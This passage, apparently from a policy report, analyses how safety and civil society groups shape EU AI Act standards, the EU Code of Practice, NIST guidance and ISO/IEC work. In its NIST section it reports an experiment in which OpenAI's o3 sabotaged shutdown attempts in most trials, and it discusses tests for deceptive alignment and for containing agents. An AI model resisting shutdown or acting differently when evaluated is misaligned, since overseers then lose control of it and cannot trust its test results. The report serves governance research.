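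Both documents are voluntary, but companies have good reasons to follow them. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that any company following it meets the matching legal requirement. A company that ignores the standard has to interpret the law itself and defend its reading if a regulator disagrees. An expert who changes one sentence of a standard can therefore change what many companies do without a vote by legislators.

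### From request to legal effect

The Commission starts the process by requesting a standard. The request lists the parts of the law to cover and sets a delivery date, and representatives of the national governments have to approve the request. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. The two bodies had already set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for the work in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its first draft of the Act.

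Working groups within JTC 21 write the drafts. The experts in a working group must agree unanimously, or at least reach consensus, before a draft advances, according to a guide by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023). The national organisations then comment and vote on it in a stage called enquiry. Their comments often conflict. If one country wants a clause tightened and another wants it loosened, the working group must find a compromise or reject one of the comments. A country whose comment is rejected may vote against the standard in the formal vote that normally follows.

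After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, but it has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. Before citing it, the Commission checks that the standard satisfies the request and matches the law.

| Stage | Who decides | How a non-profit can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission and national governments | Respond when the Commission consults |
| Drafting | Experts in a JTC 21 working group | Send an expert |
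| Enquiry | National standards organisations | Comment through one of them |
| Formal vote | National standards organisations | Help decide its country's vote |
| Citation | Commission | Send officials evidence that the standard falls short |

Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission may then restrict the citation or withdraw it.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to gain legal effect. It covers a company's internal procedures, such as how it tests its AI systems and reports serious incidents. It applies in every sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). BSI, Britain's standards organisation, put the draft out for comment on 30 October 2025 (*BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence*, 2025). CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted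 standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*). The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply only with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The company still has to show by other means that, for example, its hiring software is accurate enough.

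The Commission had asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but the first citation came ten weeks after 2 August 2026, when the duties they explain were due to apply. The EU postponed those duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. The standards committee had no power over legislation, yet its lateness helped to delay a law by more than a year. A safety group that wants the duties to apply soon may therefore do more good by helping to finish an adequate draft than by holding out for a better one.

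### What an expert can change

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until those that remain are "acceptable". Pouget and colleagues use this word to show what a standard can add. It could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, who should judge this, and when the provider ought to consult other people. Suppose a working group starts with this clause:

> The provider shall judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and record its reasons.

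An expert from a non-profit might propose a longer one:

> The provider shall consult people the system is likely to affect before judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It shall record their objections and its response.

The first clause lets a company that sells hiring software decide alone how many good applicants it may wrongly reject. The second would require the company to consult job seekers and answer them in writing. The change would affect every provider that wanted the presumption of conformity.

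Neither clause gives inspectors a limit for acceptable risk. Food-safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have decades of test results. Pouget and colleagues think AI experts are unlikely to be able to set similar limits, because AI systems vary so much and have so little history. The European Commission nevertheless told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in February 2026 that it will check whether the standards' requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether their tests are reproducible. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail was one of the main problems.

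This gives technical advocates an opening. A working group that cannot say how to measure something, and knows the Commission may reject the result, has good reason to listen to someone who can. The Commission had already rejected the easier option of using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It ruled that the standard could not satisfy Article 17, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act.

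Controversial proposals are less likely to make it into a standard. Pouget and colleagues point out that a working group may settle a dispute by leaving out the disputed material, even if the standard then covers less than the Commission requested. If several countries objected to consulting job seekers, the group could drop the expert's clause.

### The price of a seat

A non-profit can join a committee of its national standards organisation, usually for a fee, and help decide how its country comments and votes. The committee may also nominate one of its members to draft text in JTC 21. Britain has left the EU, but BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, so a London group such as ControlAI could in principle do this through BSI.

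The fee may be a smaller burden than the time and travel. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, and by default nobody reimburses their travel. All the AI Act projects were in drafting by September 2024, so an expert who gave EN 18286 one day a week until its adoption would have spent more than 90 days on it. Experts also attend meetings, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) announced a four-day plenary in Copenhagen. Microsoft or Google can assign someone to this full time, but a group with six staff would lose a noticeable part of its capacity, for a result that may come two years later or not at all.

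The EU pays four organisations to speak for people who would otherwise have little say in standards. They can take part without joining a national committee. According to the Commission, their average annual grants are €1.65 million for SBS (small businesses), €1.37 million for ANEC (consumers), €833,000 for ECOS (environmental groups) and €366,000 for ETUC (trade unions). These sums have to cover standards of every kind, and none of the four exists to reduce catastrophic risk.

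Some of them have gained considerable responsibility in JTC 21. SBS chairs the working group that developed EN 18286 and is also responsible for the standard on risk management. ETUC has led the committee's task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS seems mostly to observe. The Commission names three other active civil society groups: 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of public equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, which examines algorithms for bias. It names no safety group, though it gives these three only as examples.

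A group that can't afford a seat can still write to the officials who monitor the work. The Commission has seven registered observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit of its AI Office that supervises the Act. They cannot vote or draft, but they explain the law to the experts and point out faults that would later stop the Commission from citing a standard. If a finished standard fails the Commission's assessment, the Commission can consider writing its own "common specifications" instead.

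Experts who do get a seat must promise to follow a code of conduct, which requires them to work for the net benefit of Europe, even if this means setting aside the preferences of whoever pays their salary and travel. The code applies equally to a safety group's employee and a Google engineer. Outsiders can't check whether either follows it, because the experts aren't allowed to reveal what anyone said.

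### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, published figures on a sample of 143 JTC 21 members. By its count, 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent for civil society organisations. The committee's online platform shows only which national organisation appointed each expert, so the group had to identify employers elsewhere. Members with little public profile would have been the hardest to classify.

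The Commission, by contrast, says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. It cites the results of a questionnaire that the task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025, and admits that it has no official statistics of its own. The results are on a password-protected platform, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) links to a page of key findings on the committee's website.

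Business's measured share could depend heavily on how each count treats consultants. Suppose a committee has 100 experts: 45 who work for companies, 10 self-employed consultants, 9 from civil society and 36 from universities and public authorities. Business has 55 per cent of the seats if the consultants count as business, but 45 per cent if they count as independents. Neither method would show whether a consultant's client is Microsoft or a children's charity.

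Both counts also give the same weight to someone who attends twice a year as to someone who brings a draft to every meeting, and company employees are more likely to have time to write drafts. The 9 per cent figure is more informative than the dispute over who has a majority, because even the Commission's count exceeds half only when it includes academics and public authorities.

The Commission defends industry's role by saying that the work needs highly technical people and that companies will be the main users of the standards. In January 2025, it also told Corporate Europe Observatory that fundamental rights experts were taking part much more than in other product safety work (European Commission, 2025). Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies keeping the experts' employers secret.

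### The Ombudsman case

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group behind EN 18286. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold them. By then the campaigners had complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September.

The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Corporate Europe Observatory infers from these rulings that the drafting should be open too. The Commission answers that a standard has no legal effect until it is officially cited, so drafts and minutes are not law. It adds that it would have to refuse requests for drafts and minutes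 because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.

Anjinho was not satisfied and sent her staff to ask whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. In her letter, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

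The commercial argument makes some sense for drafts, since someone with a free draft might not buy the standard from CEN and CENELEC. It makes much less sense for a list of employers, because nobody would accept that in place of the standard. The Commission had earlier told the campaigners that personal data protection was also a reason to withhold the minutes, according to the European Ombudsman's opening questions. That concern applies to names, but JTC 21 could publish how many of its experts each company employs without naming anyone.

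Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted JTC 21 to adopt rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so AI companies would have to leave the committee. This is a good argument against copying the whole rulebook. The campaigners' narrower requests, that experts disclose their employers and consultants disclose their clients, would not exclude anyone.

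Sixteen months after the complaint, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November. Her requests do not bind the Commission, and EN 18286 already had legal effect. Still, the campaigners won these requests with a published report, a lawyer's paper and a complaint, and did not need a seat on the committee.

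### Tracing a proposal

It is very hard to credit any group with a change to a standard, because confidentiality rules bar experts from discussing working drafts outside the process. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), part of the committee's effort to inform the public, refers readers who want details to their national standards organisation.

In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says that it and its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements to protect consumers. It does not identify a clause that it wrote or changed. ANEC may well have changed several, but it could hardly prove this without describing discussions that its experts have promised to keep private.

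An outsider can compare the public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), with the standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted nine months later. The comparison would show what changed in that time but not who asked for it, and it would miss any proposal that the working group accepted before October 2025, which would already be in the draft. To credit a safety group with a change, a researcher would need the group's written comment, the text before and after it, and some sign that national delegations had not asked for the same change. No safety group appears to have published such evidence for EN 18286.

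Safety groups' visible contribution has been to explain the standards process and the AI Act. Hadrien Pouget wrote a guide to the standards process at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute and Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab updated it in 2025. The Institute publishes the guide on a website about the Act that it built and runs, and says the site's newsletter has more than 50,000 subscribers. The committee's own inclusiveness newsletter has about 500. Many people who have to comply with the Act may therefore have learned how it works from an organisation that lobbies on it.

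The Institute identifies itself as the website's owner, so this is not stealth advocacy in Pielke's sense. The guide reports criticisms of the standards process without advocating a particular clause. It resembles the free policy analysis that Hall and Deardorff describe, though most of its readers are probably outside government. Nobody has measured whether it changed what any reader did.

Safety groups also have less reason than consumer groups to spend years on JTC 21. The Commission's current request covers high-risk systems, most of which pose no threat of catastrophe. The Commission may later request standards on other parts of the Act. Until then, a group that is worried about losing control of advanced models and can spare only one expert would do better to work on the Code of Practice.

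### Access to the Code's authors

The AI Act's negotiators settled the duties for general-purpose models in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left much of the detail to the Code. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to write the Code. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July.

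*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders asked to take part and nearly 400 organisations were admitted. The investigation was carried out before the final text appeared and draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Both groups oppose the companies' aims, so their judgements need more caution than the documents they quote.

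They found that model developers met the chairs in separate workshops. About half of the organisations on the reported list of invitees were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations attended working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an app, voted for the ones they liked, and could not unmute themselves. In some meetings they could respond to a speaker only with emojis. The AI Office had promised them minutes of the company workshops, but sources said these never came. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 says officials told participants there that only minor changes were still possible.

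Industry also complained. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft argued that the requirements went beyond the Act.

Google was right about the numbers, but they mattered little because participants did not vote on the text. The companies' advantage was that the Code needed their signatures. One civil society representative told the investigators that without them the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The chairs could finish the text without a rights group, but the Code would lose a major developer if Meta left. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them, though they also worried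 that their presence made the process look fairer than it was.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain took a milder view. He said the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all, so the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which companies got direct access in exchange for civil society's inclusion. The chairs also had a practical reason to hold separate workshops with developers, since only developers know in detail how they test their models, though this would not justify the missing minutes.

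### How discrimination became optional

Changes to one provision in the Code are easier to trace than any in the standards. The second draft divided risks into two groups. Providers had to look for and reduce "systemic risks", including nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. They only had to consider a list of additional risks.

Google and Microsoft then sent governments confidential papers arguing, in identical words, that discrimination should be moved to the optional list. In the third draft, discrimination was on that list. A provider had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Van der Geest objected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

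The change came after the demand and matched it closely, which is much better evidence of influence than a salary or a seat on a committee. The identical wording suggests that the companies co-ordinated, though both could have copied a trade association's paper. Even so, the chairs may have agreed with the companies on legal grounds. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants just as badly as a new one. But the same definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have defended either version.

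The final Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists risks to fundamental rights among the types that providers must consider when they look for other systemic risks. A provider may therefore have to address discrimination, but only if it decides that the risk is systemic.

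A representative of an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that companies had also resisted external evaluation, in which outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities, but had fought much harder over copyright. The second draft asked companies to check that datasets bought from others respected copyright, and the third asked only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

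The final Code still requires signatories to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do such work. Safety groups had reason to welcome the requirement, but it may have survived as much because companies were preoccupied with copyright as because anyone advocated for it. Some safety groups test models themselves and could gain work from the requirement, so they should disclose that interest when they argue for it.

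### Rights groups and safety groups

Civil society organisations protested against the third draft in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. They objected that measures against violations of fundamental rights and privacy and against child sexual abuse material had become voluntary. They also opposed leaving the assessment of such harms to the businesses that build products on the models. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told Virkkunen of their "great concern" about the change in the list of risks.

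Some safety advocates shared the protesters' distrust of the companies. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told the investigators that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business and innovation but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". He also mentioned American pressure not to enforce the rules. But he was criticizing the Commission's general direction, and did not ask for discrimination to return to the mandatory list. The specific objections came from Article 19 and other rights groups.

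Loss of control and weapons, the risks that safety groups talk about most, stayed mandatory in every version, while the rights groups' concerns were downgraded. The chairs could have made both sets of concerns mandatory, which fits Bristow and colleagues' point that the two causes need not compete.

That outcome does not prove that safety groups lobbied well. The leading companies already tested whether their models could help with weapons, so a duty to do so changed little for them. Some of the people who drafted the Code also needed no persuading. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned publicly about human extinction and led the International AI Safety Report, chaired the working group on reducing risks. Rishi Bommasani, who later proposed that NeurIPS organise a scientific consensus, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

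This kind of influence is closer to that of Haas's epistemic community, whose members take official posts, than to lobbying. As a chair, Bengio could ask questions without going through the app. A rights group could fairly object that the choice of chairs mattered more than anything its own representatives said afterwards. A safety group could reply that the AI Office needed authors who understood the models, and that researchers who understand them are often worried about them. In either case, the decisive choice was the AI Office's selection of chairs, which it made before the first draft was written.

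### Standards and Code in late 2026

The committee still has most of its work to do. ETUC reported in February 2026 that drafting had sped up sharply since December 2025, but by early December 2026 EN 18286 was still the Commission's only success. The postponement gives JTC 21 until December 2027, when the first high-risk duties apply, to finish the rest. It also gives groups that want to comment on the draft risk management standard more time to join a national committee.

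The Code has no such delay. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the 2026 amendments did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which already apply. The debate has moved from what the Code should contain to what it means and whether it goes far enough.

Critics have found a gap in the Code's treatment of energy use. The Ombudsman examined possible differences between the Act and the Code, including on energy consumption reporting (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). When she closed the inquiry in October 2026, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

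The meaning of the safety rules is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published that same month, interprets the part of the Code about who inside a company must manage systemic risks. Providers have to assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. They must also supply appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities. The Code gives no figure for how many staff are "appropriate", so a safety group that knows how nuclear plants or airlines decide this can take its evidence to the AI Office long after the drafting has ended.

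## Do they change American and international standards?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more open to outsiders than JTC 21. It is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and publishes technical guidance, most of it voluntary. NIST invites anyone to comment on its drafts and has posted many of the comments it received, so a researcher can often compare a draft, a group's comment and the final text. JTC 21's confidentiality rules make that comparison very difficult.

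Evidence that a group influenced a standard comes at three levels. The first is participation, such as sending comments or joining a committee. The second is adoption, which means the final text contains something because the group asked for it. The third is changed conduct, which means a company or public body acts differently because of the text.

Suppose a group asks NIST to recommend testing whether AI agents resist being shut down. Its letter proves that it took part. If NIST's draft guidance left out the test, but the final version recommends it and nobody else asked for it, that is good evidence that NIST adopted the group's proposal. If a company then starts running the test for the first time and cites the guidance, its conduct has changed. Because the guidance is voluntary, NIST can adopt the whole proposal without any model becoming safer.

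### Writing to NIST

Before it writes anything, NIST often asks the public questions through a request for information. It may later publish a draft for comment. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a 90-day comment period on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using an AI model. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI.

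A simple uplift study might give the same task to 100 people with internet access and to another 100 who also have a model. If 20 people in the first group succeed and 35 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result could be very different if the participants were trained biologists instead of students, or had a month instead of a day. A safety group that has run such studies can advise on these choices without paying a fee or travelling to a meeting.

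The Future of Life Institute has been sending NIST comments since the agency was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its comments on the first draft focused on catastrophic and unacceptable risks, general-purpose systems and the loyalty of AI systems. The final framework, which NIST published in January 2023, advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system if it presents catastrophic risks.

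This matches the Institute's concerns well, but the Institute had praised NIST's draft for drawing attention to low-probability events, so NIST was already thinking about such risks. Other commenters may have asked for the same advice. The Institute may well have influenced the final wording, but its letter proves only that it took part in the process.

### Who joined the consortium

NIST also takes advice through a consortium it set up in 2024 alongside the US AI Safety Institute, its centre for testing advanced AI. Members sign a research agreement with NIST. According to MeriTalk, they can contribute expertise, products, data or models.

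Seven of the first members listed in NIST (2024) work mainly on the risks of advanced AI: Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), FAR AI, METR, Redwood Research and SaferAI. OpenAI, Google, Meta, several banks and the tractor maker Deere also joined. All seven safety groups were still on NIST's list in October 2026, and the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience had joined them.

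Overall membership seems to have fallen sharply, from about 280 by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, to about 190 on the October list. NIST had asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting a new scope, and some may have refused or never got round to it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the civil rights group UnidosUS and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, were on the first list but not the October one.

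The consortium's new scope covers measurement, innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Its original aim was to support "safe and trustworthy AI", according to NIST's first call for members. The seven groups joined under Biden and stayed under Trump, which is good evidence that they will work with an administration of either party.

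It is much harder to find out what they achieved there. FedScoop reported that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST sometimes thanks the members collectively. It says the consortium's expertise helped shape NIST's classification of the tools AI agents use, which separates agents that can only read information from those that can also change things.

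Similarly, members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which works on monitoring and containing AI agents, gave feedback on guidance that NIST and two security agencies issued in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance covers incidents in which agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. Collective thanks do not show whether METR or OpenAI changed any of the text.

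### From safety to super intelligence

The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026. In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

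For now, the order gives the new term the same legal definition as AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Safety groups use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. An official who applied the new definition to the Future of Life Institute's petition against superintelligence might read it as a call to ban even ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

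Some of the work continued after the name changes. In May 2026 the consortium's six task groups included one on chemical and biological security and another on methods of evaluating AI. CAISI's tests have also led a company to act. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its customers, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This is OpenAI's account of its own behaviour, but a specific flaw and a dated repair are far better evidence than a membership list. However, the credit belongs to the government's testers, and crediting a safety group in the consortium as well would require further evidence.

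By late 2026 the centre was in a weak position, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, although it still issued guidance.

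Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently become involved and that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would change or suppress unwelcome findings, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more attention and money. A safety group could help design an excellent test and still have no visible effect if officials never release the results.

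### One group's requests under two presidents

The Future of Life Institute wrote to NIST in February 2024, when Biden was president, and again in March 2026, under Trump. The institute's *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) described it as a non-profit that wanted to reduce large-scale risks and steer technology to benefit humanity. Mallah's *NIST RFI Response* (2026) described it as a research and policy organisation that identifies, models and mitigates large-scale risks from advanced AI.

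The requests differ more than the introductions do.

| | February 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What NIST asked about | Its tasks under Biden's executive order on AI | The security of AI agents |
| Some of the Institute's requests | Minimum criteria for unacceptable risks | Permissions that are narrow and expire |
| | Clear responsibility for managing risks | Tamper-evident logs of an agent's plans and actions |
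| | Guidance for "open" models | Limits on agents creating more agents |
| | Attention to military uses | Risk assessment by people with no commercial interest in the system |

The Future of Life Institute's 2024 and 2026 responses to NIST probably differ mostly because NIST asked different questions. The 2024 questions, as the Institute summarised them (Future of Life Institute, 2024), followed an executive order that covered subjects ranging from synthetic images to the most powerful models. In 2026 NIST asked about a narrower technical subject, and the Institute gave a more technical answer.

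The Institute kept making its more alarming claims under the new administration. Mallah cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down in 79 of 100 trials. He asks NIST to have the most advanced systems tested for deceptive alignment, which here means behaving differently when a system detects an evaluation. He also wants monitoring systems that can stop an agent automatically, because an agent may act faster than a person can respond to an alert.

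Mallah does add an argument that suits a government keen on innovation, writing that the public and businesses will adopt AI agents "more confidently and readily" if NIST deals with these problems. He also mentions that the Institute belongs to industry working groups on agents. This could be the kind of adaptation Leicht accepts, in which a group gives officials a true reason they already care about. But according to the America First Policy Institute, CAISI had itself said that security worries were slowing the use of agents in government, so Mallah may simply have been answering that concern. Without answers to the same question under both presidents, nobody can say how much the change of president mattered.

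Other groups offer only loose comparisons. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a consortium member, praised the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse as a step towards reducing "catastrophic risks". In 2026 Caroline Siegel Singh, the federation's AI programme manager, stressed the need for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" when she spoke to the Associated Press about the centre. She was talking about the centre's independence, so the different wording isn't good evidence that the federation had softened its views.

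GovAI researchers also answered the 2024 request, in *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order*, and noted that the views were their own and not GovAI's. Such a disclaimer lets an institute's staff recommend policies without committing the institute to them, though officials may not remember the distinction.

The October 2026 guidance is the best evidence that Mallah's submission was adopted, but the overlap is too general to credit the Institute. The recommendations for companies include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behaviour and confirming that they have contained an agent before it resumes work. Any guide to handling incidents would probably advise containment, and NIST had also heard from more than 400 people at a workshop in May, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Institute's 2026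 letter, like the earlier ones, is therefore firm evidence only of participation.

### Votes and liaisons at ISO and IEC

No single government can rename or abandon an international standard. ISO and IEC write their AI standards together in a subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. World Trade Organization rules require member countries to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, and Europe's JTC 21 can also adopt international standards. A clause agreed in SC 42 could therefore end up in the laws of countries where no safety group has an office.

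Only countries vote, each through its national standards organisation (ANSI in the United States). At the main voting stage, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If only participating countries vote, with 22 for and 8 against, the draft has its two-thirds majority but fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against it.

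As in Europe, a safety group can work through its national committee. An international organisation can also apply to become a liaison, which lets it contribute directly. The ISO/IEC rules have three categories of liaison.

| Category | Who it is for | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Organisations that contribute to a committee's work as a whole | Receive documents, attend meetings and nominate experts to working groups |
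| B | Intergovernmental organisations that want to stay informed | Receive reports on the committee's work |
| C | Organisations that contribute to a particular working group | Take part in that group's technical work |

None of them gives an organisation a vote. According to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), an organisation must apply separately to every international committee it wants to join, and the committee votes on whether to admit it. EU-funded European groups can join any CEN or CENELEC committee without applying, so joining is easier for them in Europe than internationally.

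A liaison can still have some influence by commenting on drafts, and its experts can propose wording in a working group long before the countries vote. For example, a liaison might suggest that companies report every test they ran, including those their model failed. The delegates from Canada and Japan might defend the idea in the vote, but if no country takes it up, the liaison can do nothing more.

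Category A also favours associations, because applicants must have members and be open to new ones from across the world or at least a broad region. A small research group with no members would struggle to qualify and would do better to work through its national committee. It would find few similar groups there either, since ECOS cites ISO data in which consumer interests make up less than 1 per cent of the stakeholders recorded in technical bodies.

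A seat or liaison status is evidence that a safety group participated, but no group appears to have published the drafts and comments that would let readers trace a clause in an SC 42 standard to its proposal.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Even a group that gets a clause into a standard might not affect the models it worries about. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assess risks and the effects its AI systems could have on people, act on what it finds, audit itself and correct failures. An independent body can then inspect the management system and certify it.

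The standard does not set a minimum score for models, for example on tests of whether they give dangerous instructions when users try to trick them.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own limit | 5% of attempts | 0.1% of attempts |
| Test result | 4% | 0.2% |
| What managers did | Recorded the result and approved release | Released the model without recording the breach |
| Likely audit finding | Followed its procedure | Broke its procedure |

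Company A's model failed twenty times as often as Company B's, but Company A has the better case for a certificate. An auditor could question a 5 per cent limit if the company had no sensible reason for it. But the auditor mainly checks how the company makes decisions, and a company can keep excellent records and still make bad decisions.

A safety test measures how a particular model behaves. The uplift study described earlier could show that a model makes people 15 percentage points more likely to complete a dangerous task, however well the developer is run. But the result does not set a limit on acceptable risk. Ana and Ben, the two experts who disagreed about that limit, could agree on the 15 points and still disagree about release. A test also covers only the version that the evaluators had, so the developer needs a procedure for testing again after each major change. A safety group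 therefore has reason to want both tests and procedures, and should object when a company presents one as proof of the other.

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. The certification shows that an auditor accepted the company's procedures. To show that the standard changed Anthropic's conduct, someone would need to know which procedures the company introduced to get certified.

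### Testing with the British government

In Britain, some safety groups have both commented on documents and worked with officials on tests. The government's Frontier AI Taskforce named ARC Evals (now METR) and the Center for AI Safety as partners in September 2023, and added Apollo Research the following month. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in 2025. It began under a Conservative government and continued under Labour, so such work does not depend on one party.

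These partnerships are strong evidence of participation, because an evaluator that designs or runs a test contributes more than one that is only listed as a member. They could also change a developer's conduct without any standard, if a test result led it to delay a release or repair a safeguard. But the announcements came before any results, so they are not evidence that this happened.

### Neutrality in China

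The Chinese state runs the national standards system, and a government agency represents the country at ISO. Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, works on AI safety with Chinese researchers and companies. In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. The framework uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The laboratory then tested recent models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red line.

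The laboratory used the framework and published results, which is better evidence than participation alone. But the laboratory also helped write the framework and might have run similar tests anyway. The framework is not a national standard, so its use does not show that Concordia AI has changed one.

Non-partisanship in the narrow sense means very little in China. The Communist Party allows no competitive national elections, so a group has no opposition candidate to endorse. It cannot win support from rival parties either, since the few smaller legal parties accept the Communist Party's leadership. A group working there has to cooperate with officials who answer to the ruling party, and it would be unreasonable to call this partisan in the way that backing Republicans in Washington would be.

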